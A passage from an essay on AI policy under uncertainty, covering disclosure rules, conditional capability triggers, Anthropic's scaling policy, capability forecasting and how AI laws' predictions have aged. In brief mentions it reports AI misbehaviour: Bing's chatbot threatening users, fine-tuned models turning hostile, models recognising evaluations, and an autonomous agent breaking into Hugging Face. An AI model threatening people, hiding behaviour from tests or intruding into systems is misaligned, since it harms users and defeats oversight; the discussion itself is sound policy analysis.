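Those shared policies would all give governments more information. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that the lack of evidence about AI's dangers is a reason to pass such policies soon. If lawmakers demand strong proof before they regulate, they may never get it, because developers hold much of the evidence and decide what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what caused it. A good safety record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine flights before it was destroyed on its tenth launch.

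Casper and colleagues also argue that companies have long asked for more evidence in order to delay regulation. They print three similar-sounding quotations without attribution and invite readers to guess the sources, which are a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, a 1990 paper against climate action, and a 2024 letter in which members of Congress criticised SB 1047. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to regard the demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay".

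The comparison is a fair warning about motives, but it doesn't show that the critics of AI rules are wrong. By 1965, researchers had linked smoking to a great many deaths, whereas no AI catastrophe has happened, so there are no deaths to count. People may ask for evidence because they want to delay, or because there isn't much evidence. The environmental cases are closer to AI, since predictions of damage to the ozone layer and the climate led people to look for that damage.

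*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen others, including Narayanan, makes the best case for the other side. It argues that the risks behind "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence, and it calls for research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what people could already do with tools such as a search engine. That is the right question to ask about the Advanced Models Act, because a model that only repeats what is in a library adds little danger. Casper and colleagues reply that the article's goals are too vague for anyone to know when researchers have met them, and that five of its authors had industry ties it did not disclose. The undisclosed ties are a good reason to check the argument carefully, but they don't refute it.

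The two articles disagree less than their titles suggest, because the high standard applies only to policies that commit a government heavily. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring manufacturers to print nutrition facts is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. On this view, a government could introduce the Advanced Models Act's duty to test models first and postpone the duty to withhold those that fail.

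They propose 15 goals for process rules. A government could require developers to:

- register their frontier models, even those they don't intend to release;
- have an independent party assess the risks;
- state how much computing power they use and where it is;
- document how they would shut a system down; and
- report serious incidents promptly.

Another goal would let courts compare a defendant's safety documents with those of its competitors. Without a duty to keep such documents, companies have a reason not to write their worries down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning businesses that an engineer's email about a design flaw could help somebody sue them.

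### Whether disclosure is cheap

Casper and colleagues call the downside of a registration rule "practically negligible" because, at worst, some companies would do more paperwork than regulators intended. For the same reason, they think compute thresholds are good enough for deciding who must register, even though compute is a poor measure of danger. The advocacy group Center for AI Policy's *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024) describes most disclosure duties as "lightweight". Neither source gives a figure for the cost of these requirements.

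Whether a policy is worth having under every forecast probably depends on the duty it imposes. A developer already knows how many chips it uses, so reporting the number costs almost nothing. An independent assessment needs expert staff and outside access to a valuable model, and monitoring continues for as long as people use the product. Letting courts compare safety documents is meant to be expensive for careless companies, but it might also lead developers to write for a future judge instead of giving their engineers' honest opinion.

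Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do even the more burdensome things on the list. Legal duties would therefore add less to those companies' burden, but would also give governments less new information from them. A law would add most by binding competitors that have promised nothing and companies that might later drop their promises. California and New York now require some of this disclosure from the largest developers.

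Information prevents a disaster only if somebody acts on it. In the earlier example, a rule costs 1 unit and cuts by a fifth the chance of a disaster costing 1,000 units. Suppose legislators think the chance of the disaster is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%.

- If it is 1%, the rule saves 2 units on average, for a net gain of 1.
- If it is 0.1%, the rule saves only 0.2 units, for a net loss of 0.8.
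- If legislators pass the rule without knowing which is true, they gain 0.1 units on average.
- If disclosure reveals the answer first, they pass the rule only when the chance is 1%, and gain 0.5 units on average.

Disclosure is therefore worth having if it costs less than 0.4 units. The reports would be worth 0.175 units if they pointed to the right answer only three times in four, and nothing if legislators ignored them. The calculation also assumes that no disaster happens while everyone waits for the reports. A disclosure law doesn't require anyone to predict what AI will do, but its supporters are predicting that the reports will be informative and that legislators will respond in time.

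### From a test result to a legal duty

Under a conditional rule, or if-then rule, legislators set duties in advance that take effect only when someone observes a specified capability or event. Bommasani's article recommends something similar, a blueprint that matches policies to the conditions that would call for them.

The Advanced Models Act could become a conditional rule as follows.

1. A developer recruits 200 people without laboratory training and asks them to carry out a harmless procedure that needs the same skills as making a pathogen.
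2. It gives half of them the model and the internet, and the other half only the internet.
3. If people with the model succeed at least twice as often, the developer must block dangerous requests, protect the model's files from theft and refrain from publishing them.
4. Until it has done all this, it may not release the model.

Suppose 10 of the 100 people with only the internet succeed. The duties begin if 24 succeed with the model, but not if 13 do. People who disagree about whether dangerous models are coming could vote for this rule, because if none appears, the only cost is the tests.

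The results are hard to interpret. If 18 people succeed with the model, the success rate is 1.8 times as high as without it, just below the trigger. But with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 3.7, so the model might not help at all or might almost quadruple the success rate. The legislature therefore has to decide who bears the burden of proof. If a regulator must prove that the model doubles the success rate, even 24 successes are not enough, because the interval for that result starts at 1.2. If the developer must rule out a doubling, even a model that made no difference in the trial would trigger the duties. Larger trials would narrow the interval but take longer. The conditional rule was supposed to avoid the argument over the burden of proof, but interpreting the test requires settling it.

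Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had trouble telling whether a condition in its Responsible Scaling Policy had been met. The policy is a voluntary set of conditional rules that the company adopted in September 2023. For example, if a model could help significantly with biological weapons, the company would apply stricter safeguards (ASL-3). In a post about the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. It could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

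Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution in May 2025. It developed filters to block dangerous requests and answers, and found the burden reasonable. So a conditional rule can work even when it is unclear whether its condition has been met, if whoever applies it is willing to act early. But the same uncertainty made it harder for Anthropic to persuade other developers and governments to act.

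A conditional rule also requires someone to predict which safeguards will be enough. Anthropic described the safeguards for its earlier AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in detail but left those for ASL-4 and beyond largely undefined, because it couldn't tell what models several generations away would need. And like any test before release, the test that triggers the rule can miss abilities that appear only later.

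### Whether the promise holds

Anthropic's original policy included a much more demanding promise to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that, under the new version, the company would not stop developing a model it classed as dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.

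Anthropic's reasons included slow government action and the possibility that no single company could achieve the safeguards it expected to need at higher levels. It cited a RAND report which found that protecting models against the most capable attackers is "currently not possible". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes its further argument that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

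Someone at Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that the company had always been free to revise the policy and had said it might if other developers made no similar commitments. That is a fair defence against the charge of breaking a contract, but it also means the pledge was never much of a guarantee to the public. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through four more versions between April and July.

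This is one company's experience, but it is what one would expect from voluntary triggers. Anthropic kept its promise when the safeguards were affordable and it could build them alone, but it withdrew the promise to pause before reaching the levels where keeping it looked very costly. A law would deal with part of the problem because it would also bind domestic competitors. Legislators could still weaken it as the trigger approached, when developers would have most to lose and would lobby hardest. The legislative slowness that Dickinson and Frazier complain about would help here, because it would make the law harder to weaken in time.

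In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well a model follows its users' intentions and human values). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the decision, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The delay shows that a leading developer can sometimes delay its work voluntarily. But outsiders can't plan around a pause when the company decides whether it happens and how long it lasts.

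In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a general halt to AI development but now wants legislation to slow it. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he would let regulators block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He also proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version.

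Amodei suggests no values for the thresholds and would leave a qualified agency to set them. The agency's staff, rather than legislators, would then have to predict which capabilities will be dangerous before anyone had been hurt.

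## How well future AI capabilities can be predicted

Amodei's proposed agency could set sensible thresholds only if its staff had some idea what the next models could do. Analysts have predicted the overall pace of improvement fairly well over a year or so, but they have been bad at predicting when a particular ability will arrive, and they have hardly any record of predicting how a new model will behave. Premise 2 of the objection to forecast-based rules, which holds that projections from current AI systems are unreliable, is therefore too sweeping.

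### Many tests on one scale

A single benchmark (a standard set of test problems) is a poor guide to long-run progress because it soon stops distinguishing the best models from one another. The research organisation Epoch AI finds that this usually happens within one to three years. Its Epoch Capabilities Index gets round the problem by putting 41 benchmarks on one scale, as Epoch AI's *Overview* explains.

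The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score is then

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the benchmark's slope determines how fast scores rise with capability around that point. A statistical program finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. The scale has no natural units, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

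The best models have improved steadily on this scale. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at about 126 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 at about 162 in June 2026. It finds that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives a score of 167 to the OpenAI model of that name, released in September 2026.

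One forecast is now old enough to check. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, estimated in October 2025 that the leading score was rising by 0.55 units a year on its original scale (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were 0.84 units apart on that scale, which corresponds to 20 points on the current index, so the forecast amounts to about 13 points a year. Starting from GPT-5, that implies a score of about 164 in September 2026, with a range of 161 to 167 across the confidence interval. The actual score was at the top of that range. The forecast was good, though the conversion is rough because Epoch AI has since changed its statistical method.

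A forecast made two years earlier would have been much less accurate. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, though the earliest values are very uncertain. The slower trend predicted progress well until developers found a better way to train models. Extending it from April 2024 would have given about 147 for September 2026, which is 20 points too low. That error is as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

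An average also leaves out information that legislators need. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that most people solve nearly all the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI but do little better than chance on difficult science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single number can rank people and models correctly on both. So even if an index score is a good summary of general progress, it doesn't establish whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

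### Measuring tasks in human hours

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their capabilities by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled professionals on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then gives the same tasks to a model. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it fits a curve to show how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks take professionals longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve reaches 50%.

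The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long a task takes people, and models usually finish much sooner. A model with that horizon cannot necessarily do everything a person could do in two hours. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, all released in 2025. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. The horizon doubled every 196 days over the whole period from 2019, but every 89 days from 2024.

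That difference matters for a law that looks a few years ahead. Two years after Claude Opus 4.5, the slower rate would give a horizon of about 70 hours, or less than two weeks of full-time work, while the faster rate would give about 1,570 hours, or nine months. Both forecasts extend a trend in METR's own data, and legislators would probably want different laws depending on which one they expected.

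The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its task collection from 170 to 228, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI models than tasks that take people two minutes. Raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

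By the spring of 2026, the best models had reached the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *A benchmark is a sensor* gives a simplified model of how any test loses precision near its upper limit. A result in the middle of a benchmark's range might fix an AI's index score to within 0.75 points, while a score of 95% might leave an error of about 4 points.

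METR published an update in November 2026 with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) gave it a name that fairly describes the problem, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, adds that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models are weaker at work that needs judgement. For instance, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

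### Real work inside AI companies

Success on tidy benchmark tasks may be a poor predictor of success at work. Naam's November 2026 critique, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style estimates with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their own researchers' use of AI. He calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates would be 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

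Those multiples depend partly on Naam's adjustments and on which people are timed. METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who knows it well might finish the same task several times faster. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also reports modest results without Naam's adjustments. In October, agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) succeeded on an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Their success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

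Naam also argues that AI's performance on real work is improving much more slowly than benchmarks predict. That may be right when the standard is an 80% success rate, but OpenAI's figures suggest faster improvement at lower rates. Agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, so the length of task they could do at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. A forecaster can correctly predict that AI will improve and still be badly wrong about when anyone could leave a model to work unsupervised.

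The trend might also speed up as AI does more of the work of improving AI. METR studied this at Anthropic for eleven weeks and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it was very unsure of that share.

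Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, which would explain why it could speed up while the industry's leading public score rose at its usual rate. But if the acceleration spreads to the rest of the industry, forecasts that extend the past rate will be too low.

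### Sudden jumps on particular tests

A smooth average can hide abrupt changes. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments in which the player has to work out the rules, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Less than six months later, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's working memory.

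FrontierMath Tier 4, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, had a similar history. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score was about 5% in July 2025 and 97.6% in September 2026. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and, between the two dates, corrected the Tier 4 problems and reduced their number from 50 to 43. But corrections on that scale could not by themselves account for the increase.

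The Epoch index partly explains such jumps. On a benchmark with a steep slope, a small gain in general capability produces a large gain in score. Epoch AI estimates that a model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on the original ARC-AGI, but about 35 to do the same on WeirdML, another benchmark. At 14 points a year, the ARC-AGI gain would take less than a year and the WeirdML gain about two and a half years.

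This would still not have helped much in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had an index score of 155, and Astra later reached 167. If a forecaster had known these index scores in advance and assumed that ARC-AGI-3 was as steep as the original ARC-AGI, the formula would have predicted a test score of about 6% for Astra. Astra actually scored 62.7%. ARC-AGI-3 turned out to be much steeper, but nobody could measure its slope while every model was scoring close to zero. Ho and colleagues recognise this problem and think it makes their method overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

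### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued about sudden jumps in AI capabilities since at least 2022. That year, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Wei, Tay and colleagues, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Arithmetic was one of the paper's examples.

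Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many apparent jumps in language models' abilities came from how researchers scored the answers. For example, if a sum has a five-digit answer and the model gets credit only when every digit is right, a model that gets each digit right half the time scores about 3%. At 70% per digit it scores 17%, and at 90% it scores 59%. The underlying skill has improved steadily, but the score appears to jump. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit instead, much of the suddenness disappeared.

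Evidence that abilities improve smoothly under some measures is a strong reply to the claim that they appear without warning, but it is less useful to a regulator than it seems. Many dangerous tasks are all-or-nothing. A weapon, for example, may not work if one step in making it goes wrong. To predict when AI could do such a task, the regulator would have to find a measure that improves smoothly and know what score the whole task requires.

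Developers can sometimes predict a large model's capabilities from smaller models. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted how well GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It also describes a test on which larger models had been doing worse, until GPT-4 reversed the pattern. Later work suggests that the programming result was not typical. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed attempts to predict large models' performance from small ones. It found that a simple trend fitted well in only 39% of cases, and that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

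OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since proposed that developers publish a more basic measure, perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts unfamiliar text. A model that gave every correct next word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Perplexity is useful for comparing what models learn in pretraining, the first stage of training, when they learn to predict text.

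Perplexity would have been a poor way to forecast AI abilities. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi observes that OpenAI's figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. Yet GPT-5.2 scores 27 points higher on the Epoch index. Most of the improvement came from later stages of training, which perplexity does not measure. Zvi also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI development, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level.

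### Forecasters' mistakes in both directions

Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress on benchmarks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. On three other benchmarks, superforecasters gave the results that occurred probabilities of 7% to 20%, and experts gave them 21% to 44%. In 2026 the Institute concluded that the median expert on its newer panel was probably still underestimating progress by a wide margin.

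Specialists have also underestimated AI progress recently. Ajeya Cotra of METR published forecasts on 14 January 2026 and within weeks thought her software forecasts were much too conservative, as she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. The best model then had a time horizon of about five hours, and the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a little less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Claude Mythos Preview came close to that, or passed it, by May. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's central estimate of the speedup at Anthropic was a factor of about two.

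Others have guessed too high. When the AI Futures Project graded its scenario *AI 2027* in early 2026, it found that measurable progress during 2025 had been roughly 65% as fast as predicted. Naam calculates that the original scenario's estimate of the length of real research tasks AI can now do is more than a hundred times too high. But Zvi thinks METR's findings at Anthropic put AI research several months ahead of the scenario. Their verdicts differ because Naam is grading how long models can work reliably on real tasks, while Zvi is grading how much models speed up a company's research.

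On Metaculus, the expected date for the first "weakly general AI" has also moved later. In July 2026, it was August 2028. The question requires one system to pass a demanding conversation test, do well on two written tests and master an old video game. The date can therefore move later even while models improve quickly, if nobody builds or tests a system that meets all four conditions.

Another forecast is still unresolved. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* calculated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year. It predicted that growth would return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable share of spending on compute.

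Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's test scores, and at least some have overestimated what those scores would mean in practice. These errors count against the view that AI forecasts are simply hype, because trained forecasters with no product to sell were too sceptical about how well AI would do at mathematics. They count equally against treating each record score as proof that the most dramatic scenario is on schedule.

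### From today's model to the next one

Developers would like to test for a dangerous ability before any model has it, so they usually look for a precursor, a lesser ability that should appear first. For biological weapons, the precursor might be spotting mistakes in a laboratory procedure, which a model should learn to do before it can guide a beginner through the whole procedure. If current models can't spot the mistakes, the developer assumes it can safely train the next model.

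Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that nobody can justify this assumption. One improvement in training might produce both abilities at once, or they might appear so close together that the developer doesn't test in between. A model might also learn the dangerous task without the precursor. In *Declare and Justify*, they add that forecasters could earn trust through a good record but had none at the time. The Epoch forecast is a modest start, though it concerned average capability. A good record for weapons-related abilities would require many correct predictions of when particular models would acquire them.

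Even tests of a present model can miss what it can already do. One benchmark suggested that GPT-4 Turbo could exploit only 5% of a common type of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them after several attempts. A test can therefore show that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 1* makes the same point about behaviour. A model that tells no lies in 100 tests might still lie in other situations. It could even be lying 3% of the time in situations just like the tests, since a model that did so would have about a 5% chance of getting through all 100.

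Behaviour is harder to forecast than ability because a small change in training can alter it in unexpected ways. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of ordinary questions unrelated to code, whereas the original model gave none. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues found that leading models could distinguish tests from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could.

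Barnett and Thiergart, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want developers to list the assumptions behind their tests and justify them to outside experts. They would let governments halt development if the justification is inadequate. The list would be useful under almost any law. But Barnett and Thiergart also believe that developers cannot currently justify some of these assumptions, so their rule could amount to a ban on further frontier development. Such a rule would need a much stronger argument than the weakness of the tests.

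### From a test score to a social harm

Two models with the same success rate can pose very different dangers. Suppose each succeeds in 5% of attempts at a harmful task. The first breaks into computers. If each attempt is cheap, independent and hard to trace, 60 attempts give it about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and an attacker could make thousands. The second helps someone through a long laboratory procedure. Each failure wastes weeks of work and expensive materials, and may attract the police, so the person may never make a tenth attempt.

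Testing a model also doesn't show how many people will try to misuse it or how good the defences are. METR similarly warns that an eight-hour time horizon on its tidy tasks doesn't mean AI can replace someone who works an eight-hour day. Most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score.

A forecast of harm also needs evidence beyond a reliable prediction about AI, and some of that evidence may be easier to get. For example, a health ministry can find out how many hospitals run outdated software without knowing anything about next year's models.

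### Which of the Act's predictions hold up

The record supports the general expectation behind the preamble of the Advanced Models Act, that models will be considerably more capable within a few years, and gives legislators good reason to distrust anyone who is confident that they won't be. It doesn't support the date the preamble gives for when models will be able to help with biological weapons. A legislature could honestly say that this ability might arrive within a few years and that nobody can tell which model will have it first.

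The compute threshold in the scope clause has less support. The best models improved greatly between 2023 and 2025, with little change in how well they predicted text, which is what OpenAI's perplexity figures measure. The amount of compute used in pretraining would therefore have been a bad guide to what the models could do. Compute may still matter, since developers may have used more of it in later stages of training.

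For the duty to test, the record supports acting on a failed test more than relying on a passed one. A model fails if it helps untrained people with the relevant laboratory work, and the regulator can act on that direct evidence without a forecast. If the model doesn't help them, the result applies only to that model with the tools the testers gave it. This is another reason to repeat the assessment after release, as Anderljung and colleagues propose, and not to let one model's pass count for its successor.

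The duty to withhold a model needs the most justification, because it rests on the assumption that release would probably do more harm than good. Measures of capability, such as an index or a time horizon, can't establish that. Its sponsors would need separate evidence about who might misuse the model, how often they would succeed and what would stop them.

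## How the predictions written into AI laws have aged

Legislators in Europe and the United States have written predictions about AI into laws and bills, and some are old enough to check. Their general expectation that models would soon become more capable and more dangerous has held up. They were less accurate about the details, such as which systems would be dangerous and what the first serious incidents would look like. The effect of those mistakes has depended on who could correct them and how quickly.

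### Sorting AI by its uses

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021 and described it as future-proof. The draft sorted AI systems by their intended use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring, put heavy duties on high-risk ones in fields such as education and law enforcement, and left most of the rest alone. This approach rested on a prediction that a system's danger would depend on its intended purpose, and that its maker would know that purpose before selling it.

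The EU's draft AI Act followed the principle of technology neutrality, under which the law regulates what a technology does without naming it. The EU had built this principle into its telecommunications rules in 2002, and those rules largely kept up with new kinds of network because every network still carried messages. But a large language model has no single purpose. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people used the same model to draft contracts, write software and ask about chemistry, and the draft Act had no category for it. The EU "scrambled to modify" the Act, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

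The final Act, which came into force in August 2024, requires every company that provides a general-purpose model to document it. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. During the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy objected that such rules would break with technology neutrality. The rules did break with it, and this made the Act more future-proof, because it would otherwise barely have covered the systems that now worry legislators most. The Act's definition of an AI system, which names no particular technique, has lasted better than the assumption that each system has one purpose.

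Critics such as Schrepel can fairly count the original lack of rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act as a failure of foresight. Legislators corrected the mistake, but they were lucky with the timing. If ChatGPT had appeared two years later, they would have had to amend a finished law. The Commission could not have added a chapter on these models by itself, because it can only add high-risk uses to the Act's list within the fields already there.

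The 10^25 figure is easier to change. The Commission can raise or lower it, or add other measures of risk, through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. Officials can also correct a bad prediction one model at a time, because a provider can argue that its model is safe despite being above the threshold, and the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. But these powers give elected legislators less say in partly political decisions, such as how much risk the public should accept.

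### The bill that California's governor vetoed

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million to train. Nobody was known to have trained such a model. President Biden's 2023 executive order had used the same compute figure for its reporting duties. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) noted that these duties therefore applied only to systems more advanced than any that existed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

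SB 1047 would have gone well beyond reporting by requiring developers to be able to shut down any covered model. It would also have barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a biological weapon that caused mass deaths or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million in damage. The bill rested on a prediction that such harm would come from the largest and most expensive models.

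Governor Gavin Newsom made a competing prediction when he vetoed the bill that September. He warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so a law limited to the largest ones could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting, the test the EU had started with. But he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, which amounts to asking for better forecasts.

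So far, the evidence favours the bill's sponsors on which models would cause trouble first. The incident that most alarmed Congress in 2026 was a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The intruder was an autonomous agent built on OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Newsom's prediction could still come true, because abilities that first appear in the largest models tend to reach cheaper ones later.

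Newsom also said that a framework for AI had to be adaptable, and the bill was more adaptable than his message implied. From 2027, a state agency would have set the compute threshold by regulation. However, the agency could not have removed the minimum training cost of $100 million, so it could never have extended the bill to a dangerous model that cost less to train.

### California, New York and Illinois

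Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. It keeps the 10^26 threshold but lets developers decide which precautions to take, so its drafters did not have to predict which safeguards would work. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it, and developers have 15 days to report most critical safety incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later laws.

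New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* finds that the three laws share their scope, definitions and main duties, and that each adds provisions of its own.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enacted | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | Mid-2026 |
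| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | Audits begin in 2028 |
| Distinctive feature | Protection for whistleblowers | An oversight office | Yearly independent audits |

The fines are small. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, and RAISE allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* reports. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue. The laws probably depend more on publicity, and on what officials do with the information companies report, than on fines.

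New York's law has already changed once. The version Salib defended in 2025 covered developers that had spent at least $100 million on training. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, legislators introduced an amendment in January 2026 that aligned the Act with California's, and the governor signed it in March. This is weak evidence against the view that legislatures are slow to revise AI laws, because the governor had agreed to sign the original bill only if legislators amended it. The law was also still a year from taking effect, and no company had yet adapted to it.

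California will find it harder than the European Commission to revise its threshold. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but the threshold stays at 10^26 until legislators pass another bill. This process is slower, but it keeps the decision with elected officials.

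### How fast a compute threshold goes out of date

A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate over time because each year developers use more compute for their best models and need less to reach any given level of capability.

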